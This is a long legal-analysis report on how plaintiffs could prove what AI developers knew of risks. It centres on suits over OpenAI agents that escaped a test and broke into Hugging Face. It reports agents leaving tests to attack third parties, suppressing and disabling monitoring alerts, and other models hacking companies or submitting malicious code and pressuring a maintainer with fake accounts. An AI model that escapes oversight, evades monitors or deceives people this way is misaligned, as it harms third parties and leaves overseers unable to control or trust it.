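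Outsiders have checked little of what happened in May. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They looked mostly at July 7 to 13, according to their report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Congressman Greg Casar complained that the investigators could not examine the agents' use of message boards from May onwards. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew what during the most important weeks.

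### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations, which remain unproven, "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but may not yet be able to prove.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says the company knew that these models behave unpredictably and can take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, and that it deliberately left off or removed safeguards while experimenting. California also alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and broke its own internal policies. If the state can prove all this, it will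 have shown that OpenAI knew about the kind of danger that led to the attack.

California is more cautious about the weeks before the attack, when it alleges OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign suggests recklessness, while missing one may only be negligence. California can leave both possibilities open because its claims don't depend on which is true.

The figure that drew most attention comes from California, which says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as The Straits Times reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI's staff had known of 40 such incidents by June, the attack in July could hardly have surprised the company. But the total doesn't show how many incidents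 came before the attack, when staff discovered each one, or how serious they were. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a company might each count as one incident. An incident in May that was discovered in September couldn't have warned anyone in July. The admission does prove that OpenAI knew of more than 80 losses of control by mid-November, which would matter a great deal to someone harmed in December.

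The state blames OpenAI for the missing detail. The attorney general served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. The rules of discovery and privilege will determine how much more OpenAI must hand over. Jurors might find the refusal suspicious, but refusing in October would not prove that the company knew of a danger in June.

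The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California says that, by the company's own account, it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that staff made the connection on July 20. It said it then notified Hugging Face, which had already publicly disclosed a security incident on July 16. In both accounts OpenAI learned of the attack after it had happened, so the disagreement is relevant to the quality of its monitoring but has little bearing on what it knew beforehand.

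Some of California's evidence comes from after the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The state also cites research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. This evidence supports the state's argument that the danger continues and that a judge should order changes, but it can't show what OpenAI knew in July.

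California brings two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and neither requires proof of recklessness, though the coverage can suggest otherwise. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state in its headline as "alleging deception and recklessness". Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI understood the danger, and a win would not establish conscious disregard for use in a later case. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Awareness still affects how much OpenAI might pay, because a judge setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law has to consider, among other things, how wilful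 the misconduct was.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI says that since the attack it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. This is a good answer to the charge that it hid the incident or failed to learn from it, but it does less to explain why the evaluation kept running after June 27.

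A different suit over the same attack does depend on what OpenAI knew. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running out of control. The nonprofit also relies on a state law in force since January, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, and the dates suggest that its staff first linked their agents to the Hugging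 Face break-in about a week after it happened. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### What the other incidents tell their developers, and everyone else's

Similar incidents at developers other than OpenAI soon became public. By August 3, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. That day, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether such events could make a company liable under the federal hacking law. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that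 a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

After the date of its disclosure, a developer can't say that the danger was theoretical. From July 21 at the latest, OpenAI knew that its agents could leave a test and attack a third party. From July 30, when it made its first disclosure, Anthropic knew that a Claude model might treat a real company as part of an exercise. The obvious remedy is to check the test's network connection and tell the model the truth about it.

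In October the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which casts doubt on the second half of that remedy. In one of the institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If Anthropic faced a claim over a later attack of this kind by the same model, it could no longer say it had expected an honest instruction to be enough. In Anthropic's favour, newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and the institute had run the test with the model's hacking safeguards off.

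It is harder to say whether a rival's incident counts as notice. An incident at one company warns another about its own product only if the two products share the feature that failed. AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways and run similar hacking tests, so news of the July attack gave each of them a reason to check how well its own tests were isolated. Safety staff at Google and Meta very likely read about it. In late July, a rival could still reasonably have believed in good faith that its models were better behaved or its tests better isolated, but that belief became less reasonable with each disclosure. A jury would want to know whether the Meta and Google tests ran before or after July 21, because a company whose model broke out in August would already have had the warning.

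Pusateri's remark about "every major AI lab" suggests that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but from November onwards it also makes it harder for OpenAI, and perhaps for the others, to call an escape from testing unforeseeable. The remark doesn't prove that the labs knew of this risk before July, because the other companies' disclosures came after OpenAI's.

Official reports could one day supply more dates, but the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

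How far an earlier incident helps to prove that a developer knew the risk depends on how closely it resembles the harm. Suppose again that a stranger uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the developer knew how capable such models were, but the agents in that attack acted without orders, whereas the hospital model followed a criminal's. A court might well admit the earlier attack as notice of the model's abilities, but the defence could argue that stopping a model from acting without orders takes different safeguards from stopping a malicious customer. The defence could not make that argument if an agent got out of a test and shut down the hospital's computers by itself.

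Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove fault for that accident, because companies might then be afraid to make them. That protection doesn't cover later accidents, so OpenAI's repairs will also matter in a future case. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If someone lets a run continue in 2027 as the on-call staff did on June 27, the plaintiff can cite both the earlier attack and the company's written rule.

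### Warnings from staff and outsiders

A warning, unlike an incident, is someone's opinion, and it is easier to prove that the defendant received it than that it was right. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. A plaintiff who offers a warning only to show that it reached the defendant avoids this rule, because the warning's truth doesn't matter for that purpose. To prove that the danger was real, the plaintiff needs other evidence, such as test results or the author's testimony.

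A warning doesn't prove that the person who read it believed it. A manager at a large AI company may hear several alarming predictions a week and be right to doubt most of them. The warnings in *Knoller* were persuasive because they were about two particular dogs, and the dogs then behaved as people had said they would. A warning to an AI developer is similarly persuasive if it names the system and the danger, and the recipient then acted in a way that makes sense only if they took it seriously, such as ordering an investigation and then cancelling it.

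California quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote of a meaningful risk that AI progress would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They know the company's work, and a loss of control did happen in July. But they were writing about the pace of AI progress and a future catastrophe, and a manager could not have learned from the quoted sentence that a particular set of tests was leaking. The forbidden internet access that the internal team noticed in late May was far less dramatic, but the team's observation is much better evidence.

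Florida also alleges that OpenAI suppressed warnings. The state's announcement of its lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" as well as ignoring them. Suppression is harder to prove, since Florida would need to identify the warning, who suppressed it and why. It is also more damaging, because nobody can suppress a warning without knowing about it.

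A dispute that began in October shows how uncertain such evidence can be. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

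Neither account shows that the researchers had warned OpenAI of a danger that later hurt someone, so the dismissals alone prove nothing about notice. They would matter if documents showed that one of the three had reported a specific risk and that a manager had wanted the report stopped. That would be evidence that the manager had understood the risk, and perhaps of wilful blindness. If the documents showed a plain breach of confidentiality, a plaintiff who had built a case on the dismissals would lose credibility. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, staff will put fewer warnings in writing, and later plaintiffs will have less evidence of what the company knew.

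Warnings from outside at least have clear dates. On August 3, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about what they called its "complete lack of oversight and transparency" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In November, four nonprofits suing five developers listed further incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). All of these came too late to warn anyone about what happened in July. For a harm after August, they are good proof that OpenAI had heard these concerns. But the states were relying largely on what OpenAI had disclosed, and probably told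 its engineers little that was new. Letters like these also tend to go to a company's lawyers, who don't decide whether to stop a test.

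## Internal documents obtained in discovery, and whose knowledge they prove

Most of the evidence described so far is public because a company chose to publish it. OpenAI wrote its own timeline of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic decided which parts of its risk report to redact. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand the rest, including whatever OpenAI's on-call staff wrote to one another on June 27. Such messages may show exactly what their senders and readers knew. Unlike a system card, however, they are not published in the company's name, so the plaintiff must also persuade the court that what these people knew counts as the company's knowledge.

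### How a plaintiff gets the documents

After the plaintiff files a complaint, the developer usually moves to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Federal rules let a plaintiff allege knowledge in general terms, but the surrounding facts must make that allegation plausible. This is hard for plaintiffs because the best evidence of what a company knew is in its own files, which they generally can't see until the case survives the motion.

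xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed at this point in June 2026, when a federal judge dismissed its trade secret suit against OpenAI and refused to let it try again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. In September, OpenAI asked another federal judge to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

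In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he had long conversations with a chatbot, and some of her claims survived the motion to dismiss, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties later settled, and settlements are one common reason internal documents never reach a public trial.

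A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss sends the company requests for documents. The lawyers then argue about whose files to search, for which months and with which search terms. The requests must be relevant and proportionate to the case, so a request for "everything about safety" will fail, while one for "every test of this model's ability to disrupt hospital networks" has a good chance. Search terms matter because a search for "hospital" may find nothing if the staff referred to the problem by a code name.

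The plaintiff can next take depositions, in which witnesses answer a lawyer's questions under oath before the trial. The plaintiff can also require the company to choose a witness to speak for it. The company must prepare that person with the information reasonably available to it, so the witness can't just reply that another team handled the matter. Chief executives are harder to question because many courts want the plaintiff to show first that the executive has knowledge nobody else could supply. An email in which the executive personally set the release date would help show this.

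If the company refuses a request for documents, the plaintiff can ask the judge to order it to comply. Sensitive documents usually go to the plaintiff's lawyers under a protective order, which forbids them to publish the material or use it outside the case. The lawyers may therefore have the decisive document for years before the public sees it.

The pace of discovery varies widely. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that a former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. About a week later, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to hand over his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The main group of ChatGPT injury cases stalled for months. On February 3, the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated twelve suits and barred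 discovery motions until a judge was in place to run them. Lawyers for some of the families had told the court to expect terabytes of data and numerous depositions.

Discovery also exposes plaintiffs to requests for private information. In one of those twelve suits, OpenAI reportedly asked a dead teenager's family for documents from his memorial service and a list of attendees (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*). The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". A company may have a legitimate reason to look for other causes of a death, but some families will drop a case rather than answer such requests.

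Prosecutors can get internal documents sooner than they could through discovery, because a grand jury can subpoena them before anyone has filed a charge. A company, unlike a person, can't refuse by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

### What to ask for

The table relates the most useful documents to the four questions from the start of this report: which risk people knew about, how large they thought it was, who knew and when, and whether they went ahead without an adequate response.

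| Document | What the plaintiff hopes to find | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | The full results, including any that the company left out of the system card | Which risk, and how large |
| Release sign-off | Names, dates and the material the signatories had in front of them | Who knew, and when |
| Risk-acceptance memo | A manager's written decision to leave a known weakness unfixed | Whether they responded |
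| Objection from a member of staff | A specific warning, and the reply to it | Who knew, and whether they responded |
| Chat messages | What people thought of the danger when they were speaking freely | How large |
| Drafts of the system card | Who removed a finding, and the reason they gave | Who knew, and how large |

Risk-acceptance memos come from computer security, where a manager signs a form accepting that a weakness will stay unfixed for now. Such a memo is about as close as a company comes to recording conscious disregard of a risk. It can also be the defence's best document if the manager gave good reasons why the risk was small or the benefit justified it. A memo without reasons is much more useful to the plaintiff.

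Chat messages are vivid but unreliable evidence. Suppose an engineer wrote "this thing is going to kill someone lol" two days before a release. Jurors would remember it, but the engineer may have made the same joke about every product for years. The message would be much stronger evidence if the next one were "seriously, did anyone fix the hospital thing?" and nobody answered.

The strongest evidence often comes from comparing a private report with the published card. Say the developer in the hospital example wrote in its card that its safeguards "held up well against outside testers", but the private report records that they held in 80 attempts out of 100 and that most of the failures involved stolen accounts. Anyone who read the report and then approved that sentence would struggle to claim they hadn't noticed the failures. The difference also suggests that somebody thought the figure would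 worry people, which tends to show that they took it seriously themselves.

A gap between the internal report and the published card can have innocent reasons. A developer shouldn't publish instructions for defeating its own safeguards, and it may have fixed the weakness before release. The person who shortened the card may have worked in communications and not understood the number. Drafts and comments help show which explanation is right. A comment like "Cut this, it's a recipe for attackers" gives a good reason for the omission, while "Cut this, legal will never let us ship" is very damaging to the company. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, makes the comparison easier by requiring developers who redact the safety documents it covers to keep the unredacted information for five years.

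### Musk v. OpenAI

The fullest look inside an AI developer so far came from a lawsuit about money. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. In January 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his claims and sent them to a jury (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). The evidence at trial that spring included emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

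Musk lost because the nine jurors found, after deliberating for only two hours, that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict on May 18 (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). They found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put him outside a three-year limit (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)). The jury therefore made a finding about the plaintiff's knowledge and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or ignored a danger.

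The documents remained useful after the claims ended. Two weeks after the verdict, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quoted Brockman's diary from 2017, including the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all." Florida took its quotations from news reports of the trial. Once a document has been disclosed in open court, any later plaintiff can use it as a lead without first winning a discovery dispute.

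The diary is weak evidence of recklessness. It concerns OpenAI's corporate structure five years before the company released ChatGPT, and it doesn't answer any of the four questions about a particular risk. At most, it suggests a motive. If a plaintiff proved with other evidence that OpenAI understood a danger, the diary might help persuade jurors that the company took the risk for money, which would make the risk harder to justify.

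Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, testified in an October 2025 deposition in the same case about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", a phrase that now appears in injury suits such as the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Sutskever said that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so parts of the memo record what she had told him.

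Courts also generally don't let a plaintiff prove what a person did on one occasion by showing that he has a bad character. If Altman testified that nobody had warned him about a model, evidence of earlier lies might be admissible to attack his credibility. But even if the court disbelieved him, the plaintiff would still need evidence that someone had warned him. Sutskever's memo would be far more useful if it described Altman misleading colleagues about a specific safety test, because it would then be relevant to who knew the result.

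### The week of testing

The allegation that comes closest to recklessness concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, talked to it for months before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that Altman had brought the release forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyers told Time that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months.

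Later plaintiffs repeated the claim in seven suits filed in November 2025, which alleged that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too eager to agree with its users (Fortune (2025)). The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI of insufficient testing, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix (2026)) notes that their complaints share large identical passages. The number of suits makes the allegation look better established than it is, because repetition adds no evidence and the same few law firms filed many of the suits.

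Some of the supporting quotations are also weaker than they look. The plaintiffs in the Lines and Carrier cases quote an unnamed employee who told the Washington Post that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." The July 2024 article was about tests for catastrophic harm, not for harm to lonely or suicidal users, so the plaintiffs would have to find that employee and ask which tests were rushed. They also quote safety researcher Jan Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He posted it on May 17, 2024, four days after the release, so it can help show what OpenAI knew in the following eleven months, when the company was still offering the model to Adam Raine, but not what it knew on the day of release.

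If the plaintiffs prove that testing took one week, that would show haste, and probably that Altman knew the tests were shorter than his staff wanted. It would not show what a longer test would have found. A company that doesn't test is often ignorant of the danger, which points to negligence unless somebody suspected the danger and preferred not to confirm it.

The Raines have a better argument in OpenAI's written guidelines for the model's behaviour, because these cover self-harm, the danger that killed their son. Under the July 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse conversations about self-harm. By the release of GPT-4o, it "should not change or quit the conversation", but it also must not encourage or enable self-harm. Somebody at OpenAI must have thought about suicidal users to write that. OpenAI could answer that abandoning a person in despair is dangerous too, and that the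 new rule was an attempt to do better. The emails behind the change would show whether the people who made it were thinking about vulnerable users or about keeping people in the app.

OpenAI denies responsibility, and its formal answer of November 2025 said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, and that Section 230, a federal law protecting online platforms, bars the claims. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal to protect their privacy.

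OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o supports part of its account. In the card, published in August 2024, the company wrote that outside red-teamers had begun work in early March, about two months before the release, so the "single week" may describe one stage of testing. But OpenAI also wrote that some early testers had used language suggesting an emotional bond with the model, and that the effects needed further study. This is published evidence that the company had noticed something close to the danger in these cases. The plaintiffs will want the internal reports from that red-teaming, and OpenAI will find them difficult to withhold because it claims to have tested the model thoroughly.

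No internal red-team report on GPT-4o appears to have become public through a court case as of early December 2026, though the plaintiffs' lawyers may have received some under a protective order. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the lawyers who would lead the coordinated cases (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)), and the families' claims were still pending on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared. A related federal case may produce documents sooner, because in April a judge refused to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state proceedings, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.

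### What a company can keep back

A developer's lawyers will not hand over every document that fits a request. The best-known ground for withholding one is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the privilege to conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. The Court also said that it protects the communication but not the facts in it. If a tester emails a lawyer that the model can shut down a hospital, the email may be privileged, but she must still answer if asked at a deposition what the model can do.

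Companies sometimes copy a lawyer into messages hoping to make them privileged, and judges are used to this. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to look again at its privilege claims over 300 documents in litigation about social media addiction, after the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* describes one of their exhibits, Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual shorthand for privileged documents.

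Work product is a separate protection for material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It can cover a test, unless the company would have run the test anyway. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from a security firm. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report. The bank had already retained the firm for similar work, would have needed such a report for business reasons, and had given copies to about 50 employees and four regulators.

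A court would probably also reject a claim of privilege from an AI developer that routed all its pre-release evaluations through its lawyers. The developer promises those tests in its safety framework, its engineers use the results to build safeguards, and its leaders rely on them to decide on the release, all of which would happen without the prospect of a lawsuit. An investigation after an incident is easier to protect, particularly if the company runs two of them. After a data breach in 2013, Target had one team work out what had happened for ordinary business purposes while another helped its lawyers prepare for litigation, and a court largely upheld the privilege over the second team's work.

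A company can lose valid protection for its documents. Sharing privileged advice with an outside evaluator such as METR usually ends the privilege, although work product generally stays protected unless it reaches an opponent. A company that tells the jury its tests were thorough can't withhold the results. The privilege also doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied that exception to Meta after finding evidence that its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers.

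Some defendants have asked for a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would protect a company's honest reviews of its own failings. The argument for it is that people will otherwise stop writing risks down. A federal court accepted the privilege in 1970 for hospital staff meetings about patients' deaths, in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, but most courts have since rejected it or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to routine safety reviews from before an accident, reasoning that companies have plenty of reasons to carry them out without it. California's courts can't create the privilege, because state law leaves new privileges to the legislature.

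A judge will rarely let a company withhold an important test just because it contains trade secrets, but will often restrict who may read it. For example, the company might have to show the plaintiff's expert a model's training records on a computer with no internet connection. Such limits are sensible for a document that explains how to make a pathogen, but they also mean that a family suing in one case may not learn what lawyers in another already know.

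Finally, the document may no longer exist. A company can lawfully delete old messages on a regular schedule, such as erasing chats after a week, until it reasonably expects a lawsuit. It must then save whatever is relevant, so automatic deletion becomes risky as soon as an incident occurs. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. In an AI case, the plaintiff should also ask the company to preserve the model itself, with the settings it had on the day of the harm, since a later version may behave differently.

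### When an employee's knowledge is the company's

In the haulage example, the mechanic told the owner about the brakes. In a larger firm she would have told a dispatcher, who might have told nobody. The law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn about matters within their jobs. This rule stops a company from escaping liability by keeping its directors uninformed, and it is usually enough to prove the company's knowledge in a civil case for compensation.

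Criminal law can work in a similar way. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) traces the American rule to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates its employees had paid. Under that federal rule, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code is narrower for most serious offences, requiring that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

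These rules require one person to have the guilty state of mind, but knowledge in large organisations is often spread so that nobody has all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size and did not. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew the reporting rules. The trial judge told the jurors to add this knowledge together, so that if three employees each knew one part of the requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved, noting that companies split up knowledge when they split work among employees.

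This is known as the collective knowledge doctrine, and it would help a plaintiff suing an AI developer. One team might know that stolen accounts defeat a safeguard, while another knows that thieves are stealing accounts. But to convict the Bank of New England, the jury also had to find that the bank's failure was wilful, and for that the court relied on evidence that employees had deliberately ignored the rules or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to them. Adding facts together can show what information a company had, but it can't by itself show that anybody considered the danger and decided to take the risk.

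The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made a similar objection in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The government said that the company had concealed conflicts of interest while advising the nuclear regulator, and the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict. It worried that a plaintiff could prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to one another. But it left open the possibility that, if a company had organized itself so that no one would put the relevant facts together, that arrangement could be evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

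Both cases concerned people. In the Raine family's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped" their son's decline, which raises the question of what a company knows when only its software has registered the facts. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes an answer. He would score a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably it could have found it:

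score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

The company gets the score of the best search method it had. If the reference time is one hour and either method is wrong 10 per cent of the time, an archive search that would have taken 99 hours to find the fact scores 0.9 ÷ 100, or 0.009. An AI search that would have found it in a minute scores about 0.89. A court that had set its threshold at 0.8 would treat the company as knowing the fact only in the second case.

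Perrier is right that ignorance is a weaker excuse when a one-minute search would have provided the answer, and an AI developer has better search tools than almost anyone. But the score measures what a company could easily have found out, which fits the civil test of whether a danger was so obvious that the defendant should have known of it. Under a subjective test, the plaintiff would still need to prove that someone suspected the answer and chose not to search.

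California's rule for punitive damages is stricter still about whose knowledge counts. It looks to officers, directors and managing agents, though it is enough if one of them approved an employee's misconduct. In *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". The power to hire and fire isn't enough. The manager in that case qualified because the company had left her most of the management of eight shops with at least 65 employees. Florida's statute reaches a company if its officers, directors or managers knowingly condoned the conduct, or if the company's own gross negligence contributed to the loss.

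### A tester, a manager and an executive

Suppose the developer in the hospital example tests its model on a Monday in March. A tester pretends to be a criminal with a stolen account and gets the model to shut down a simulated hospital network in 14 of 20 attempts. She writes to her manager that the company shouldn't release the model until it has added a second identity check. On Wednesday the manager sums this up for the release committee as "some residual risk from compromised accounts; mitigations in progress", although nobody is working on any mitigations. On Friday an executive reads the summary and approves the release. In May a criminal with a stolen account uses the model to shut down a real hospital's computers, and patients die.

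The tester knew exactly what the risk was and how large it looked. She had no power over the release and did what she could to stop it, so she wasn't reckless. Her knowledge still counts as the company's for ordinary purposes. The families would have a strong case in a civil court that asks whether the company knew, or had reason to know, of the danger.

The manager is in the worst position. He had the figure, replaced it with a vague phrase, and described work that did not exist. His job determines whether his state of mind exposes the company to punitive damages in California. He probably isn't a managing agent if he only edits reports, but if he decides, for every model, which findings the committee sees, the families can argue that he sets the company's release policy in practice. Examples of decisions that nobody above him reviewed matter much more than his salary and title.

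The executive is an officer, so her awareness would count. But she knew only that stolen accounts posed some risk, and she believed that someone was dealing with it. On those facts alone, she was at most careless. The families can't prove recklessness by combining the tester's 14 out of 20 result with the executive's signature, at least in a court that follows *Science Applications*, because that would create a reckless decision that no individual made.

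Small changes to the file would alter the result. The tester's full report might have been attached to the summary, and a computer log might show that the executive had it open for eleven minutes. She might have told the manager in January to keep failure rates out of release papers, which would look like wilful blindness. Or she might have replied "which mitigations, and when?" and received a false answer, which would help the company considerably. Her personal liability is a separate legal question.

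If the file contained none of these, the families' lawyer would ask her at the deposition what she took "some residual risk" to mean. She might say she pictured one attempt in a thousand, and the lawyer would then need a message or a witness to contradict her. If she said she never asked, the lawyer would want to know whether she had asked about earlier models.

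## Public statements by executives and in securities filings

Unlike the executive in the hospital example, who left almost no evidence of what she believed about the risk, the people who run the largest AI companies have told audiences, reporters and senators for more than a decade that AI could end in disaster. A plaintiff can get these statements without a discovery order, and the speakers are the kind of officers whose awareness counts for punitive damages in California. But most of them were talking about future AI, and the most famous remarks don't mention a product.

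### What the executives said

Many of the statements below appear in two complaints from 2026, one by Florida and one by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits.

| Date and setting | Speaker | Words | What the speaker was describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014, a symposium at MIT | Elon Musk | Developing AI is "summoning the demon" | No particular harm, and no probability |
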